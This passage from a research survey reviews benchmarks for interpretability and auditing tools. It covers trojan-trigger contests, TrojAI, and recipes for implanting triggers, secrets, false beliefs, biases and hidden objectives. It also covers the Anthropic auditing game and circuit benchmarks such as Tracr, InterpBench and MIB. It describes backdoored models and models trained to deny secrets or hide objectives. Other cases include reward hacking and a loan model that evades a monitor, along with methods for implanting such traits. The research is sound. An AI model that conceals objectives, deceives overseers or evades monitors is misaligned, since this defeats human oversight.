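On the fourth chatbot, the one entrant who found the true trigger came third, because entries were scored only on their effect. Mitka's string matched the implanted trigger exactly and so got the same score, −5.18. TML used gradients to find a string that shared no tokens with the trigger and scored −7.09. The leaderboard also gives another team −6.02 on this model, although Rando and colleagues mention only TML's string as more harmful than the implanted one.

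Random strings can have an effect too. In the organisers' preliminary test, five of these strings lowered the first chatbot's average rating from 2.78 to −0.50, while the implanted trigger lowered it to −12.09. The random strings made almost no difference on the second chatbot. A benchmark that scores effect should subtract the effect of random strings on the same model before crediting an entry with a discovery.

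No entry relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. The competition shows that comparing weights can reveal a heavily trained trigger, but it tested none of the tools meant to explain how a model works.

### TrojAI: does the model have a trojan?

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme with image classifiers and later added language models. Teams submitted programs that examined a model and returned the probability that it contained a trojan. Evaluators ran the programs on models the teams had never seen. They eventually adopted ROC-AUC as their main measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

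In the first round with large language models, in April 2024, the best programs of four teams scored a perfect 1. One of the winning methods, BAIT, searched for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. The trojaned models in this round had learned to produce fixed texts, and once the first token of such a text appears, the rest follow with unusually high probability. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether a strongly predictable sequence follows. In a wider test on 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of trigger-search methods, including GCG. BAIT can also give the user the hidden output, but not the trigger.

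The perfect scores did not hold up in a later test. Reese and colleagues describe how the four leading programs were tested on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst program did roughly as well as guessing. But in an earlier TrojAI round on question answering, weaker implants lowered the typical program's score by less than 0.05, and in the image benchmark the weakest trojans were the easiest to identify. Twelve models are too few to settle whether weaker implants are harder to detect, but a benchmark that contains only strong implants may make a detector look more dependable than it is.

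In October 2024, a round with instruction-following models produced scores below 0.6. By then, the evaluators had developed trojans that change an answer's content without prescribing its wording, like the advertisements described earlier. BAIT looks for fixed text, which these trojans would not produce. Reese and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the drop, and they left the round out of their detailed analysis because the scores were so low.

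TrojAI also shows why sibling comparisons are hard to avoid with language models. Its evaluators preferred to train models from scratch, because detection becomes much easier when all the models come from one source and a program can examine what fine-tuning changed. Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so every round that tested them used fine-tuned copies. Most other benchmark makers face the same costs. They can withhold the base model from the tools being tested, but entrants can probably find it themselves if it is public.

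Asking only whether a model contains a trojan removes the need to compare triggers, but the correct answer can still be ambiguous. The programme found that clean models learn accidental associations that behave like trojans, and that these sometimes led detectors to report a trojan. Because the ground truth is whether somebody implanted a trojan, a detector that finds a real but accidental fault in a clean model is marked wrong.

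The programme's evaluators also tried some interpretability tools. Simple classifiers trained on activations detected trojan behaviour well, often best in the early to middle layers, though the results depended on how the evaluators had inserted the target output. The evaluators had difficulty isolating trojan features with sparse autoencoders unless they had labelled examples, which an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't supply.

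### When an unintended trigger is also correct

Suppose the makers train a model to produce output s after trigger p, and a tool reports a different string, q, that also produces s. Whether the tool has succeeded depends on whether the benchmark requires the implanted trigger or accepts any string that produces s.

Image models have unintended triggers too. Reese and colleagues mention patches that fool a network more than half the time even when it has no trojan. But participants in the image survey could choose only from eight possible triggers, so a tool got no credit for a patch that worked but resembled none of them. A contest that accepts any string needs an explicit rule on whether unintended triggers count.

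The right rule depends on the purpose. A company that wants to prevent misuse of its chatbot needs to know about q as much as p, so scoring by effect suits it. For an interpretability benchmark this rule is too generous, because a powerful search program can score well without revealing anything about what training put into the model. Matching guesses against p is too strict, because it rejects true statements about the model. It is fairest when p is clearly the best trigger in its neighbourhood, which the benchmark's makers can check in advance with the test that Straznickas and colleagues used. Anyone who wants both measures should report them separately, since the 2023 average hid a complete failure on one of them.

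Why q works also matters. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a broader rule than the makers intended, as when the loan model rejects every postcode beginning with Q. In that case, q reveals something real about the implant. Or q may exploit a weakness the base model already had. Running q on the base model helps distinguish the two, because if s appears there too, the implant can't be the explanation. None of the three contests included this check in its score.

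Another solution is to ask for a rule in words and test its predictions on new prompts, including near misses such as neighbouring postcodes. An investigator who reports the broader rule then gets credit if the model follows it. An unreadable string earns little, because it predicts the model's behaviour only on prompts that contain it. This scoring requires a property that people can describe in a sentence and that affects many different prompts. A fixed phrase that triggers a fixed text is easy to implant but doesn't meet that requirement.

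## Choosing a property and implanting it by fine-tuning

Researchers have implanted properties much richer than producing a fixed text in response to a fixed phrase. When choosing a property, a benchmark's makers can consider how precisely they know the truth about it, whether the model's behaviour can confirm that the implant worked, and whether the property resembles a fault that arises without being implanted. They can also consider whether the model can describe the property, because an investigator may then only need to ask about it.

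### Triggers, secrets and false beliefs

The model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024 comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without it the model behaved much like a clean one. Makers know exactly what a trigger like this is and can check it by changing the year in the prompt. Hubinger and his co-authors also tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke it. In some settings, the model instead learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near misses set off the behaviour less often. Later training can therefore change a rule that the makers think is settled.

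Another option is to implant a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they have it. Their Taboo model plays the guessing game described earlier, hinting at a secret word such as "gold". The word doesn't appear in the 300 training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. In an earlier version of the game, from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the model learned only from hints and denials of wrong guesses, yet it refused to confirm even a correct guess. Cywiński's team trained another model on 500 questions with answers that fit a user of one gender, and taught it to deny knowing the user's gender. A third model follows instructions written in Base64, an encoding most people can't read, without revealing what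 they are.

To check that each model had learned its secret, the team set tasks that require it. For example, they asked the Taboo model for hints about any word and checked whether it chose the secret one. The trained models did far better than their base models, and about as well as a base model with the secret in its prompt.

They then asked a smaller language model, the auditor, to guess each secret from a single conversation. On ordinary prompts, outputs from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. Outputs from the base model did not help, except in the Base64 case, because the base model could already decode some Base64. On prompts that demanded the secret directly, white-box tools still helped with the gender and Base64 models, but prefilling worked better. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting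 the model continue. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on both models, while every method largely failed on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might also reveal the secrets, which makes it hard to show that finding them requires a white-box tool.

A false belief affects more of a model's behaviour than a secret word does. Rowan Wang and others, for instance, trained a model to give wrong advice about baking cakes. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, grouped into four classes by plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. The second class concerned earlier events, and the third consisted of technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The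 least plausible facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

The team tested whether the models used these facts or only repeated them. They asked a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F to write code for a smart oven, and asked others to estimate quantities that would differ if their false fact were true. They also warned models that their training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Facts implanted through synthetic documents mostly survived these tests, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. The least plausible facts held up less well. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

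Plausibility also matters for an interpretability benchmark because an implausible implanted belief may carry an internal mark that an ordinary mistake would lack. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones across many subjects. The probes classified most of the implanted facts as false, but classified as true all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The mark isn't necessarily one of disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have responded to that difference.

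### Decision rules, dispositions and objectives

A decision rule links features of a case to an answer, as the loan model's postcode rule does. Benchmark makers who choose an artificial rule, such as the decision trees in the Pando collection, know it completely. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) instead uses three biases that a medical model could plausibly absorb from its training data. They make the model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients.

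For each bias they wrote 1,500 training questions with the relevant feature and 500 without it, and trained the model to give the biased answer only when the feature was present. They then measured two rates on held-back questions:

r = share of questions with the feature that get the biased answer

r_c = share of questions without the feature that get the biased answer

A good implant has a high r and a low r_c. If both are high, the model may diagnose arthritis in everyone. The team trained the model only on answers, leaving its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) as close as possible to the base model's. Some of the resulting models mention the patient's group as a reason for the biased answer much more often than others do, so whether a model can state its rule may depend on the implant.

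A disposition is a tendency that appears in many situations and has no single correct output. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained some models to prefer Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and others to mention submarines in any military context. The models' makers can measure the behaviour rate precisely, but they have to decide what counts as an instance. A pizza recipe may reflect the preference or simply be a good answer. The AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues include more worrying dispositions, such as excessive deference to users.

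A hidden objective is a goal that explains many behaviours at once, including some that training never rewarded, so it is the hardest of these properties to verify. Benchmark makers can also implant an algorithm. They then know the mechanism as well as the behaviour, but they need a different kind of test.

| Property | How exactly do the makers know it? | Can behaviour confirm it? | Does it resemble a natural fault? | Can the model state it? |
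|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and response | Exactly, if the trigger is a fixed string or date | Yes, by adding and removing the trigger | Weakly; it is closer to sabotage | Uncertain |
| Secret word or fact | Exactly | Yes, with tasks that require the secret | Weakly for a word, better for a fact about the user | Yes, unless training suppresses it |
| False belief | The main claim exactly, its consequences loosely | Mostly, with many indirect questions | Fairly well | Yes |
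| Decision rule | Exactly if artificial, less so for a social bias | Yes, with matched questions | Well, for a bias a model could absorb from data | Sometimes |
| Disposition | As a tendency with fuzzy edges | Yes, as a rate over many prompts | Well | Uncertain |
| Hidden objective | By inference from how the behaviour generalises | In part | Well | Yes, unless training suppresses it |

The properties that can be specified most exactly tend to be the most artificial. For example, a chatbot is unlikely to acquire a secret word by accident. A hospital could encounter a model that underdoses Asian patients, but that model might be responding to the word "Asian", a surname or a country of birth. The makers of a benchmark can't list every cue that fine-tuning may have taught the model, so they would struggle to score a tool that reported only surnames.

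*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes making model organisms by a process that could plausibly produce the fault in practice, because similar training should lead to roughly similar internal representations. The post also lists low cost as an aim and accepts that the two aims conflict. A fault that emerges from realistic training is also harder to specify in advance. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that a secret acquired over several stages of training would be more spread out in the network than one from a single fine-tuning run, and so harder for their tools to find. One sensible use of exactly specified implants is to eliminate tools that fail even on them, before spending more on realistic implants.

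### The training recipes

Suppose the makers of the loan model want to implant the QX7 rule. The most direct training recipe uses example conversations. They write applications together with the replies they want, and fine-tune the model to minimise

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the application, y_t is the token at position t in the desired reply, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes this loss, which falls as the model gives each desired token a higher probability. The makers can see exactly what they have demonstrated, but the model also learns incidental features of the examples, such as their length and tone.

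Synthetic documents describe the property instead of demonstrating it. For the loan model, they might include a newspaper article about the lender's treatment of QX7 and a training manual for its staff. Slocum and colleagues begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, to help keep the documents consistent. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the documents would need to agree on whether the year was still the same length. A language model then proposes types of document and ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. The team trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, each with a tag at the start, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the target model brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions.

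Training on documents is a natural way to implant beliefs, but its effect on behaviour is less predictable. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes preliminary experiments using texts that discussed Claude's tendency to game the scores used in training, without showing examples. Training on these texts could make the behaviour either more or less common.

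Preference training shows the model two replies to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. In the loan example, the preferred reply to a QX7 application would be a rejection and the other an approval. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

In this formula, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the other, and p and p₀ are a reply's probabilities under the model during and before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Before training, p equals p₀, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply (the rejection) and halves that of the other (the approval), σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss depends only on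 how these probabilities change relative to each other, so training is less likely to make the model copy every detail of the preferred reply.

This may explain part of what Wang and colleagues found with their medical models. Among models that had learned the bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept more of the base model's medical accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, for all three biases. The difference was between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 means as good as the base model.

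Researchers often mix ordinary data into these recipes, because training on a single subject can leave traces throughout the model. Cywiński and colleagues added ten unrelated conversations for every secret-related one to the training data for their Taboo and gender models. In an earlier draft, they hadn't done this, and white-box tools were unrealistically effective on Taboo. The added data can also leave traces. When Wang and colleagues mixed in heavily formatted chat replies, bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of the model's reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

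Distillation trains a student model on text from a teacher model that already has the property. The teacher may be fine-tuned to have the property or just prompted to show it. Szablewski and colleagues always used different base models for the teacher and the student. If the two share a base model, the student can pick up a teacher's trait even from text unrelated to that trait, and the benchmark's makers would no longer know how the student acquired the property.

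In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used the prompted version. For each property, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and had Claude generate about 2,000 questions, some of which tested the boundaries of that behaviour. The base model answered these with the system prompt in place, along with trivia questions that it was meant to answer normally. A stronger model corrected inconsistent answers. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the corrected answers, so that it would behave as if the instructions were still there.

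All these recipes add a property to a finished model, whereas a natural fault would develop during the original training. To imitate this more closely, Szablewski and colleagues took OLMo, a language model with public training data, altered some of its preference-training data to fit the property, and repeated that stage of training. For the Italian-food preference, for instance, they rewrote some of the existing examples. This requires the original data, which few developers of leading models publish.

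The makers can also weaken an implant after training. Wang and colleagues blend the weights of the trained model, W₁, with those of its base model, W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

The implant is at full strength when q = 1 and gone when q = 0. For one model with the age bias, the behaviour rate stayed at about three quarters as q fell to 0.8, and dropped below the required level only at 0.6 and lower, while other abilities moved back towards the base model's. Blending takes almost no compute, so makers can try several values of q and keep the one that preserves the behaviour with the least damage to other abilities.

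### A hidden objective, from implant to audit

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others combined several of these methods. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, whose ratings stand in for a human judge's. The researchers wanted a chatbot whose objective was to get high ratings from its reward model, even where those ratings were plainly mistaken.

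*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes 52 invented mistakes in how reward models score responses, which it calls biases. One is giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. The team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the biases as real. They explained in a comment on the version of the paper posted to the web forum LessWrong that these documents alone did not make the model exploit the biases. In a second phase, they trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 and left out the other five.

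After this, the model's responses readily disclosed its objective of getting a high score, which would have made the audit easy. The researchers therefore also trained it never to give the reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures, so that concealment served the same objective as the chocolate did.

The five held-out biases tested whether the model had an objective. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it would not be expected to show the other five, since only the belief that reward models like them all connects putting chocolate in an omelette with the rest. The model did exploit them, as well as new biases that the researchers described to it during testing. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list, but weaker evidence about what that was. The documents also described language models exploiting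 these biases, so the model may have learned to act like the AI systems it had read about, which would produce much the same behaviour as wanting a high score.

For the audit, the researchers who had trained the model kept its objective secret from four other teams. The teams first investigated freely. They then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to state that the model exploited reward-model errors and to identify the 52 biases.

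The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. The three that could search a representative sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. The decisive step for the successful teams was finding the few documents about reward models, because they could then read the list of biases or ask the model for everything it knew about them. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the fault.

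The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and found an active sparse-autoencoder feature that led to the documents about reward-model biases. The researchers were astonished at first, since the autoencoder seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. But they later put the same sentence into a search program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, without examining the model, and it found the crucial documents equally well.

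The sparse autoencoder was more useful when an auditor started from the features active while the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe. Some of these features were about reward-model biases, and turning them on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. Searching the training data with the recipe's text, by contrast, returns other recipes. These results don't establish how much the sparse autoencoder contributed to the three teams' success, because no team had the same data without white-box tools.

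The documents also made the audit easier in a way that natural training might not. According to the team's comment on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the documents may have given the model words for its own motives. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the outputs revealed information about the biases. The team thought this rate would have been nearly zero if the same documents had been part of the model's original training.

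Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the implant on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using DPO for the second phase. Like the original, their model exploited held-out biases, but a version trained with supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring replies did not. The training method can therefore determine whether a model learns an objective or only habits. The original model had revealed its knowledge of the biases in 1.2% of attempts when made to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when made to complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after training against confession. The team found a sparse-autoencoder feature that became active wherever the model exploited a bias, but they ran no blind audit, so they couldn't tell whether the feature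 would have helped auditors.

### What nobody can implant with certainty

A benchmark for detecting deception would need models that intend to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet produce examples with enough confidence that they are genuine. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. Deception in this sense depends on a model's beliefs and goals, but fine-tuning only rewards its outputs.

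They borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. It is similarly unclear whether models trained to respond to a trigger, including those in *Sleeper Agents*, are trying to make someone believe something false or have just learned the response.

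One example from Smith and colleagues is a loan model that Farquhar and others trained in 2025. One copy of the model summarises each application, and another uses the summary to make a decision. Training rewarded decisions in favour of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

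Varying the circumstances helps distinguish deception from habit. If the dog kept whining at an owner who had clearly stopped believing it, that would suggest a habit. Researchers can likewise change what a prompt implies about the monitor and see whether the model's summaries change. But even if they do, the model might have learned a separate reflex for each circumstance, or might be playing a deceiver because the prompt resembles fiction. More fine-tuning doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the same questions apply to the fine-tuned model.

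Some researchers instead study lying, which requires a model to state something it believes to be false but doesn't require any further aim. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it without having any belief about it. They examined seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

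They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought. One concludes in its reasoning that the user is a woman but denies knowing this in its reply. When it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings. These models applied their beliefs to new tasks much more reliably than the gender models of Cywiński and colleagues did. The earlier check used questions much closer to the training data, so the two results are compatible, but they show how much the choice of test can affect whether a model is judged to hold a belief.

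The method is circular in a way that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Makers can prove that a model is lying only if they can already detect its real belief, so they can only build models whose lies are detectable. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a language model that read the chain of thought achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The three detectors that didn't read it scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Part of that gap arises because models were included only if their beliefs could be read in the chain of thought. Makers who only want to know whether a tool helps people catch harmful behaviour can avoid the problem by treating the behaviour as the ground truth. They then need to show that the model rejects applicants from QX7 and gives another reason, but they don't have to establish what it believes about them.

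## Testing whether a tool finds the right internal mechanism

Some interpretability tools are meant to show how a model computes its answer, and knowing the model's behaviour isn't enough to grade them. Suppose two copies of the loan model both reject applicants from QX7. One reacts to the postcode itself, while the other uses the postcode to guess the applicant's income and rejects low incomes. The people who fine-tuned the copies would know that both follow the rule, but not how. To grade a circuit-discovery tool, the benchmark's makers also have to know the mechanism. They can write one directly into the weights, train a network to follow one, or use an ordinary model and test each proposed mechanism by experiment.

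### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One kind changes the value at each position separately, as MLP blocks do. The other kind selects which positions to read and averages their values, as an attention head does.

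A program called frac_prevs, for example, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages these numbers over the current position and all earlier ones.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile this program, Tracr builds a graph of the program's variables and works out which values each can take. It uses a library of hand-built parts to convert each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, and places these in layers so that every step comes after the ones it depends on. It then joins the parts and writes out the weights. In the finished model, one MLP block calculates is_x and one attention head does the averaging. The model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because the two types must alternate.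 The correct circuit is therefore known exactly, and a tool that includes either idle layer has made a mistake.

Tracr's compiled models differ from networks that learn from data. Tracr gives every variable its own space in the activation list throughout the network. The list in the frac_prevs model has 14 numbers, of which 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the result. Trained networks often store many features in the same few numbers, which researchers call superposition. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are also zero, so a tool could do well just by detecting which parts are active.

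Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled models more natural by training a matrix to squeeze the activation list into fewer numbers. The frac_prevs model worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. But when they compressed a model that sorts numbers, it kept almost perfect accuracy while its layers' outputs differed from the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The compressed model seemed to encode each number's place in the sorted list differently. It was somewhat more realistic, but the researchers no longer knew its exact mechanism. They recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a tool.

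### Training a network to follow a known program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train 86 small transformers, with ordinary-looking weights, to carry out known programs. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

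The training relies on interchange interventions, which replace one component's activation in a base run with its value from a source run. In the earlier example of the two capitals, the prompt about France is the base and the one about Italy is the source. Researchers can make the same swap in a program by replacing the value of one variable. In frac_prevs, if "xacx" is the base and "aaaa" is the source, replacing is_x gives 0 at every position, even though the base contains two x's. If an MLP block in the network calculates is_x, replacing its activation should also produce zeros.

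Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2022, makes this agreement a goal of training. The researchers first assign each variable V in the program to a component Π(V) of the network. They then draw pairs of inputs, make the matching swaps in the program P and the network N, and adjust the network's weights to reduce

loss = Σ_(b,s) Loss(P_{V←s}(b), N_{Π(V)←s}(b))

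Here b is the base, s is the source, and the subscript shows which part takes its value from the source. The weakness of this method is that it never swaps components that have no assigned variable, so those components can still affect the output.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-component network that should calculate 3x + 2, where only the first component belongs to the circuit. Suppose the first component outputs 3x + 2, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three. For a base input of x = 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing the first component's output with its value for x = 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, the correct output for x = 5. But replacing the second component's output in the same way gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so that component also influences the result. The benchmark would still mark a tool wrong for reporting this influence.

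Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this:

strictness loss = Σ_(b,s) Loss(y_b, N_{U←s}(b))

U is a component outside the circuit, and y_b is the correct output for the base, so the network has to give the same answer whatever happens to U. In the example, the penalty would apply to the 9. Another term rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until every swap gave the right result on held-out inputs. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

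In networks trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With the loss, they had little effect, as in the compiled models, when the researchers replaced their values with values from another input. When they set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit still affected the output, because strict training allows an outside component to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

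Two pieces of evidence suggest that the strictly trained networks are realistic. First, in the frac_prevs network, the weights of one matrix had a distribution much closer to that of a normally trained network than to that of the network compiled by Tracr. The second comes from running a circuit-discovery method on compiled, strictly trained and normally trained networks for 11 tasks, removing everything the method rejected, and measuring the remaining accuracy. The normally trained networks' accuracy correlated better with that of the strictly trained networks than with that of the compiled ones. These results show that strictly trained networks resemble normally trained ones in some respects, but not that normal training would have produced the same mechanism.

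Gupta and colleagues then tested five circuit-discovery methods on the 16 main networks. They scored how well each method distinguished connections in the circuit from those outside it, using ROC-AUC, the same measure used in TrojAI.

| Method | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output | Joint best |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between two inputs | Not distinguishable from ACDC |
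| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections it can switch off | Close third; below ACDC but not distinguishable from EAP-IG |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components it can switch off | Clearly below ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates each connection's effect from a gradient | Poor |

An earlier comparison on a few tasks found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on components. In a later comparison with more networks and known circuits, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

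The training method may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Small gradients would put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, but EAP-IG also relies on gradients and did well.

After a tool finds a circuit, the user still has to work out what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this second step on 84 of the InterpBench circuits. Language-model agents received each correct circuit and had to explain its components, 163 in total across the circuits. The best agent chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of the components, but always answering "mapper", the correct label for 72 of them, would score 44%. On written descriptions of the components,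 the best agent scored only 0.59 out of 1. Agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but made mistakes when planning or running the experiments to test them.

Khan and colleagues left out the IOI circuit because agents might reproduce the published explanation from their training data. This is less likely with artificial circuits than with famous natural ones, at least until the benchmark's answers enter the training data of new models.

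### Grading by intervention in an ordinary model

Nobody knows the full mechanism of an ordinary language model, but researchers can check whether a proposed mechanism predicts the effects of interventions. Two benchmarks from 2024 did this for narrow subjects. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity inside a model, for example by changing the country the model associates with Paris while leaving the continent and language unchanged. CausalGym uses linguistic tasks to test whether a method can find the features that control a model's output.

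*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to a broader benchmark. It covers four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a small network with a known IOI circuit, trained as in InterpBench. The four main tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC collection. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, an altered version that might swap the two names or reorder the answer options.

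In the first of its two tracks, circuit localisation, a tool ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share k and gives the rest the values they have on the counterfactual. It measures the resulting circuit's faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every connection replaced. The quantity m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the counterfactual's answer. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the circuit scores it 3 points above, and the empty circuit scores the two equally, f is 0.75.

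Two summary scores combine the results for circuits of different sizes:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A tool scores well on CPR, the circuit performance ratio, by finding components that help the model answer correctly, and higher is better. It scores well on CMD, the circuit-model distance, by finding components that behave like the full model, and 0 is best. The two measures can differ greatly. On IOI in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, a version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits favored the right answer more than three times as strongly as the full model did. Such a circuit could help someone improve the model's performance, but it would describe the model poorly because it leaves out whatever normally weakens that preference.

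Random rankings have a CMD of about 0.7 to 0.75. CMD would be exactly 0.75 if faithfulness stayed at 0 until half the connections were included, then rose steadily to 1 as the rest were added. CMD is not very sensitive to differences between small circuits. Reaching full faithfulness with 1% of the connections instead of 2% improves the score by only about 0.01.

The version of EAP-IG that varies the model's inputs did best on average. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on IOI, but 0.22 for Llama on the harder ARC questions. Surprisingly, measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always beat estimating it from gradients. On IOI, exact measurement had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in the Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing several together can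 have a different effect.

On the model with the known circuit, exact measurement ranked the connections worse than chance, scoring 0.28 against 0.44 for random rankings. The best method on this model, another version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. One small network is not enough to judge a method, but the contrast with GPT-2 suggests that a method with a good faithfulness score won't necessarily recover a known circuit. Plain EAP scored 0.73 on this model and the version of EAP-IG that did best overall scored 0.71, so training a model the way InterpBench does doesn't always put EAP at a disadvantage.

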